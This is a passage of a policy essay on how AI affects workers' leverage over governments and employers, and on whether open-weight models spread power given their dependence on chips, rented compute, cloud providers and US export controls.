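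Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that AI was not the most plausible cause of the 16 per cent decline reported in an earlier version of the study. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answer such doubts by pointing out that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. They acknowledge that exposed and less exposed jobs were already following somewhat different paths before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. However, SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

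French evidence is broadly similar. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France post, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring for office jobs. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

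Employers expect larger effects later. Genre and Parpais describe a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees already used generative AI, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

### Why these figures reveal little about political power

Neither the American nor the French study measures how many soldiers, police or officials a government needs to stay in power. A country could lose many junior office jobs while its government still depended completely on human soldiers, or it could have full employment and a fully automated army.

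Workers can lose bargaining power without any change in employment figures, because that power depends on whether their employer could replace them, not on whether it has. If 10,000 tax officials threaten to strike and the government has an AI system that could do their work the next day, the officials have lost most of their leverage even though they all still have jobs. Falling pay might reveal this loss, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were adjusting through hiring rather than base pay.

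Young people who can't find office jobs have lost some power over employers, but they can still vote and have more time to protest. A government may fear them more than it would if they had jobs.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. If AI companies and the firms that use their systems supplied a third of a state's revenue, its government would depend less on workers, whatever the unemployment rate. Other useful measures are how many people a police force or ministry needs each year to do the same work, and whether strikes by public employees still win concessions.

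### Owning a model does not make its owner needed

Giving everyone a capable open-weight model would not solve this problem, because the ruler would have the same model. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. A ministry clerk who does the same work can't demand much more than $10,000. If competition from free models cuts the cost of the AI system to $1,000, she can't demand much more than that. She can download the model, but the ministry has no reason to pay her to run a copy when it can run its own.

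Cheap models may therefore weaken her position even as they give her new abilities. Her bargaining power depends on what the ministry would lose without her:

Value of the person = work done by the person with the model − work done by the model alone

Suppose a tax ministry has an AI model that checks 100 returns an hour alone and 130 with a clerk's help. The clerk is then worth 30 returns an hour to the ministry. If a better model checks 200 with or without her, she is worth nothing to the ministry. Whether rulers need people is therefore a separate question from how widely those people own the model.

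Drago and Laine recognise part of this problem. They want to spread AI widely, partly through open weights, but they also want developers to build tools that make people more useful instead of replacing them. They are particularly worried about AI that costs around $20,000 a year, because a company could afford it in place of an employee but few individuals could afford to use it to compete. They think cheap open models would prevent that, and that small businesses could adapt them with their own data and local knowledge. Drago has since co-founded Workshop Labs to build models that serve individual users. According to MATS's *Luke Drago*, Workshop Labs recently joined Thinking Machines, a larger AI company.

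In Drago and Laine's plan, people remain useful because they have knowledge, judgement or data that others lack. Everybody can have the model weights, so the weights give nobody an advantage. They admit that making people more productive is not a permanent solution, but hope it will give societies time to spread ownership and strengthen their institutions.

A person with a brilliant AI model at home has no officials to carry out its plans. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin was powerful largely because millions of people carried out his orders, and better advice would not have given an ordinary Soviet citizen the same power.

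Cheap models could still help citizens organise. A union could use one to translate its leaflets, answer members' questions and plan a strike in several cities at once. Even a well-organised strike fails if the employer can replace everyone, though good organisation might help with an election campaign, lawsuit or protest. Governments can also use AI to identify the organisers. Drago and Laine think AI may eventually make it much easier for people to act together, but they expect it to replace workers first.

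The best time to use these tools is therefore while governments still need people. A cheap model might help essential workers coordinate a refusal. Like soldiers who expect to be demobilised, these workers would do better to ask for votes or shares in AI companies than for higher wages.

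## What users of open-weight models still depend on: chips, compute and cloud providers

A union that downloads an open-weight model to help plan a strike still needs a machine to run it on. A small model can run on a member's laptop, but the best open models need a server that costs as much as a house, so nearly everyone who uses them rents time on someone else's. The server's owner has some control over what the union can do, and depends in turn on suppliers of chips, software and new models. Cutting off access reduces people's ability to fight by taking away a tool they use, but it doesn't change how much a ruler needs them.

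### Why the largest models do not fit on a home computer

To produce text at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in fast memory:

Memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

After quantization, a parameter often takes half a byte. A model with a trillion parameters then needs 500 gigabytes (GB), plus working memory that grows with the length of the text and the number of users. A top gaming card holds 32 GB. An Nvidia H200 data-centre card holds 141 GB, so four would have little room left after loading the weights. People therefore usually run such a model on a standard server with eight H200s, which has 1,128 GB.

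In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers on language technology and found that the median open model had 8 billion parameters. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) gives the sizes of two much larger models from the Chinese developer Z.AI. The table applies the formula to them.

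| Model | Parameters | Memory at half a byte each | Smallest practical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median open model in research papers | 8 billion | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 375 GB | Eight-card server |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Eight-card server |
| GLM-5.5, not yet released | About 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | Two such servers, or one with newer cards |

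Many of the largest models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. This makes them faster but hardly reduces the memory they need, because the next token may use a different part. Enthusiasts can link several expensive desktop computers or leave some of the weights on a disk, but the model then runs much more slowly.

People who run a model on their own laptop have few of these problems. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, note that a popular free program can start a model with one typed command, and that Apple's laptops have become a convenient way to run one. No host can then see what the user asks or refuse to answer, but the model is weaker.

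### Why a shared server costs less than a private one

In November 2026, renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times. Eight of them cost $57.52 an hour, or about $504,000 a year.

A single user would waste most of that money. To write each token, the chips have to read the model's weights, a large amount of data, from memory, and this takes longer than the calculations. If many people send requests at once, the chips can read the weights once and use them for everyone.

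Suppose the server generates 50 tokens a second for one person, at a cost of about $320 per million tokens. With 200 people using it at once, each might get only 25 a second, but the total would be 5,000, and the cost would fall to $3.20 per million. A private server costs the same when idle, so if its only user needs it for one hour in ten, the cost rises to $3,200 per million. A company with customers in many time zones can keep its machines busy all day.

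Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that dozens of companies host open models, generally for less than a tenth of what the leading closed models cost per token. A hospital with sensitive records, or a firm with enough work to keep a server busy, may do better running its own. For most people, though, the cheapest way to use a large open model is through a hosting company, which can cut off their access. They therefore have to choose between low price and freedom from supply control, which the musket offered together.

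### The companies behind the chips

A server's owner has far fewer suppliers to choose from than its users do. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, which uses figures from 2024 and 2025, puts Nvidia's share of the graphics chips used for AI at more than 80 per cent. Nvidia designs these chips but does not make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90 per cent of the market for manufacturing the most advanced chips, and its managers said in 2024 that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines TSMC needs to print extremely fine circuits.

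Other inputs also come mostly from a few companies. SK Hynix, a South Korean company, supplies more than half of the fast memory that AI chips need. Cadence, Synopsys and Arm together account for more than 60 per cent of the market for chip-design software.

Any of these companies could stop the work of those further down the supply chain, but each depends on a few very large customers, so governments are more likely than companies to order a cut-off. The United States has the most power to do this, because its export rules also cover many foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. In May 2025 it told makers of chip-design software to stop selling to China without a licence, then lifted the restriction about five weeks later as part of a trade deal. A chip can take years to design, so the short cut-off probably did little lasting damage.

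Software also ties users to Nvidia. Its CUDA platform, which lets programs use Nvidia's chips efficiently, is the industry standard, and a generation of developers has learned to use it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes "enormous switching costs", though it also lists Chinese projects that aim to replace each layer of the platform.

A user who can switch providers still has to check that the model works properly. Ríos and colleagues cite a test in which the accuracy of one open model, GLM-4.6, ranged from roughly 0 to 85 per cent depending on which company ran it. The same weights can give different answers because hosts use different software and settings as well as different chips.

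### What happens when a cloud company cuts off a customer

Ownership of the data centres has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022. Three-quarters of Google's share is chips it designed itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do.

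Cloud computing is just as unevenly distributed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count that found public cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which companies rent out computing, in only 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had regions with the graphics chips that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. In most countries, groups that need a large server have to rent one abroad.

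Cloud companies have cut off customers several times:

- In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, after a US senator's staff asked about it. WikiLeaks quickly moved to other hosts.
- In January 2021, Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with the American right, a few days after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about five weeks.
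- In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with a large Russian shareholder, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court and had its services back in about a week.
- In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after press reports that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The unit had reportedly moved its data already.

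These cases show what a host can do, although none of the customers was mainly running an open-weight model. Under the chokepoint test, a tenant has almost no stock of computing, so the damage depends on how quickly it can find another host. Parler took weeks to find one, partly because other companies also turned it away.

A customer with open weights should usually recover faster, because it can load the same file onto another company's server, which a customer who depends on a closed model can't do. Dong and colleagues found that 20,575 of the papers they examined used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A third of those papers used at least one version that its developer had shut down by June 2026, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. The researchers lost access even though the developers were retiring old products rather than punishing anyone.

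In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) regards the terms of a cloud contract as a kind of private government, since they can determine what research a customer may do and when an account may be suspended. The danger is greatest when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can review them effectively. Nayara and Parler both took their providers to court, but the judge in Parler's case refused to order Amazon to restore its service.

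Marciniak adds that many competing models may run on the same cloud. The union may have ten open models to choose from and still lose access to all of them if its cloud provider closes its account.

### Who will release the next model

Users of open weights also rely on companies that spend heavily on models and then give them away. Alderson thinks fewer companies will do so. Meta, once the best-known developer of open models, did not release the weights of its Muse Spark models. Alibaba has increasingly offered new models through its own paid service first, and has kept some there. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. DeepSeek, by contrast, has made its licence more permissive.

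A developer's change of policy applies only to its future models, and the Kimi clause would not affect a tenants' association. But if the best developers stopped releasing weights, open models would gradually fall behind.

Some developers of open models also depend on their closed rivals through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing this, which is partly why Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. A company that sells closed models can therefore slow down open ones without restricting their developers' access to chips.

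### The American rule on rented chips

The United States began restricting the sale of advanced chips to China in 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, aims to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

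Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres that start serving such customers after receiving their chips. Data centres already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

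The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-card servers. The total includes linked data centres that work as one. A Chinese company that rents a single server to run an open model would use about 1 per cent of the allowance, so the rule is aimed at training and very large services.

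Moonshot, which developed the best open-weight model available in early December, seems particularly exposed. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited by The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. Z.AI's next flagship could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

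These were forecasts made when the rule was a week old, and the Moonshot forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which licences might prevent. If it came true, users of Moonshot's models everywhere, including in Brazil and Kenya, would have to wait longer for a better model because of a rule aimed at China. The newest model is on average three months old when releases come every six months, and six months old when they come once a year. The Kimi weights users already had would work as before.

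The same rule formally repeals earlier AI export controls that officials had never enforced. Those controls included one on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. The American government has dropped its control on weights while tightening its controls on compute, which are much easier to enforce.

It is uncertain whether the United States will keep up the pressure. It had eased its controls in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. China can also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened to do so before the new rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

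### Which losses come at once and which take years

Some of these dependencies are much more urgent than others. Users already hold the weights they have downloaded and the chips they have bought, but they rely on suppliers for continued access to rented compute and for the new chips and models that keep them up to date.

| What the user relies on | If the supplier stops | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
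| Weights on the user's own computer | Nothing changes | Keep using them |
| Chips the user owns | They work for years, until they break | Repair or replace them |
| An open model on a rented server | Access ends at once | Move the weights to another host |
| A closed model | Access ends at once | Change to a different model |
| New chips | The user cannot expand, and falls behind over years | Use existing chips more efficiently |
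| New open weights | The model becomes dated over months or years | Adapt the old model |

Compute resembles ammunition only for people who rent it, since they must keep buying more, as a rifleman must replace the cartridges he fires. Someone who runs a model on their own machine uses electricity and wears out the chips a little, but the weights are the same after a million answers. If chip sales stopped, the owner of a server could keep working as before.

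Chips also need much less upkeep than Afghanistan's Black Hawks did. If 5 per cent of an owner's working cards failed each year and no replacements arrived, 77 per cent of the original cards would still work after five years.

Smuggling is more effective for the same reason. An army used up smuggled gunpowder by firing it, but smuggled chips keep working, so even small shipments accumulate. Gomes mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough for more than 650 eight-card servers.

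In another respect, though, depending on compute is worse than depending on ammunition, because users can't stockpile computing time the way they can store cartridges for decades. Someone who rents compute and expects to be cut off can only finish urgent work early and save the results, or buy a machine.

Chips also lose their relative value quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, accounted for less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue. Using old chips, like using old models, is a disadvantage mainly against a better-equipped rival.

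A purchased chip remains a stock only if the seller cannot disable it remotely. Gomes proposes building controls into the hardware that would provide proof of what a chip was doing and limit large unapproved jobs. He presents this as a way to keep open models available while preventing serious misuse. It might achieve that, but a chip that needs continuing approval is no longer fully under its owner's control. Whoever gave the approval would have power over the owner, much as a seller of cartridges has power over a rebel army. The effect on ordinary users would depend on how large a job had to be to need approval.

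### Whether open weights spread power

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) make the best-known case that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. They accept that open models let people inspect, reuse and build on AI, but argue that AI also requires data, labour, software frameworks and compute, much of which a few large companies control. They add that companies often use talk of openness to strengthen their position. In an earlier version, *Open (for Business)* (2023), they complained that "open" was often closer to marketing than to a technical description.

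Since then, Meta has stepped back from open models and Chinese companies have come to release the strongest ones, so open AI is harder to describe as mainly a strategy of big American tech companies. Open models have come within months of the best closed ones, and useful models run on laptops. But the five largest owners of compute now hold a larger share of it, and sellers of chips and cloud services were among the most prominent supporters of Microsoft's letter in favour of open weights, much as Widder and colleagues would have predicted.

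The opposing view is that compute will become a commodity, something that many sellers offer on similar terms. Gomes summarises the argument for this view but does not fully accept it. New technologies that need a lot of capital often start with a few producers and then spread. The cost of AI hardware has been falling by about 30 per cent a year, so a server that costs $400,000 now would cost about $67,000 in five years, which a large union could afford.

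Alderson also argues that a market with few sellers can behave competitively if customers have a cheap alternative, as happens with a medicine when a generic version appears. If the leading AI companies raised their prices fivefold, many customers would switch to open models. On this view, open models help keep prices down even for people who never use them.

Gomes has good reasons to doubt that commodity prices would end dependence. Prices have fallen most for running models, not for training them, and the compute for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. People who can rent a foreign company's service at a low price still depend on that company. Competition among hosts does not remove the bottleneck behind them either, just as having ten petrol stations does not protect a town if its only refinery closes.

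The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of power. Widder and colleagues are probably right that open weights will not reduce Nvidia's or Amazon's power over the industry. But a person who already owns a laptop and a model does not need Nvidia's permission to use them. Market concentration matters a great deal to someone who wants to train a new model, somewhat less to someone who rents a server, and very little to someone who runs a small model at home.

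### Chinese chips, small models and public computers

Chinese chips are the most important alternative to Nvidia's. The OECD cites an estimate that Huawei had 28 per cent of the Chinese market for AI accelerators in 2025 and Nvidia had 54 per cent. According to Ríos and colleagues, DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips and serves it on Huawei's.

Nvidia still dominates training. Ríos and colleagues found signs of Nvidia's chips in 1,581 of almost 3,900 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, though they couldn't identify the hardware for at least 40 per cent. They also found that the performance of American chips was improving faster than that of Chinese chips. Chinese factories don't have ASML's most advanced machines, which makes it harder for them to catch up.

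A second source of chips makes it harder for either Washington or Beijing to cut everyone off. It helps a country that has quarrelled with Washington much more than it helps a dissident in China, where the government has great influence over domestic suppliers. Buyers elsewhere would gain most if they could use both kinds of chip, which requires software that works well on either.

People who use small models avoid almost the whole supply chain, because they can run them on computers they bought for other reasons. To stop this, a government would have to restrict ordinary laptops. But small models are limited to easier work. They may be able to translate a leaflet or search a set of documents, but a group that needs to find flaws in well-defended software will probably need a larger model. Dong and colleagues found that the use of models with more than 70 billion parameters was still concentrated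 in fewer research institutions than the use of small ones, which suggests that size remains a barrier even for professionals.

Publicly funded computers could help with larger models. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, points to the American National AI Research Resource and the European EuroHPC programme, which offer compute to researchers. These schemes still buy most of their AI chips from the same few companies. They also belong to governments, so a group in conflict with its own government could not rely on them for long.

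A trained model can remain available after its developers lose access to the computers they used to train it. In 2022, the international research group BigScience trained BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer. Training used 384 Nvidia chips for almost four months. France could have ended the project before training finished, but once the researchers had published the weights, neither France nor Nvidia could take them back.
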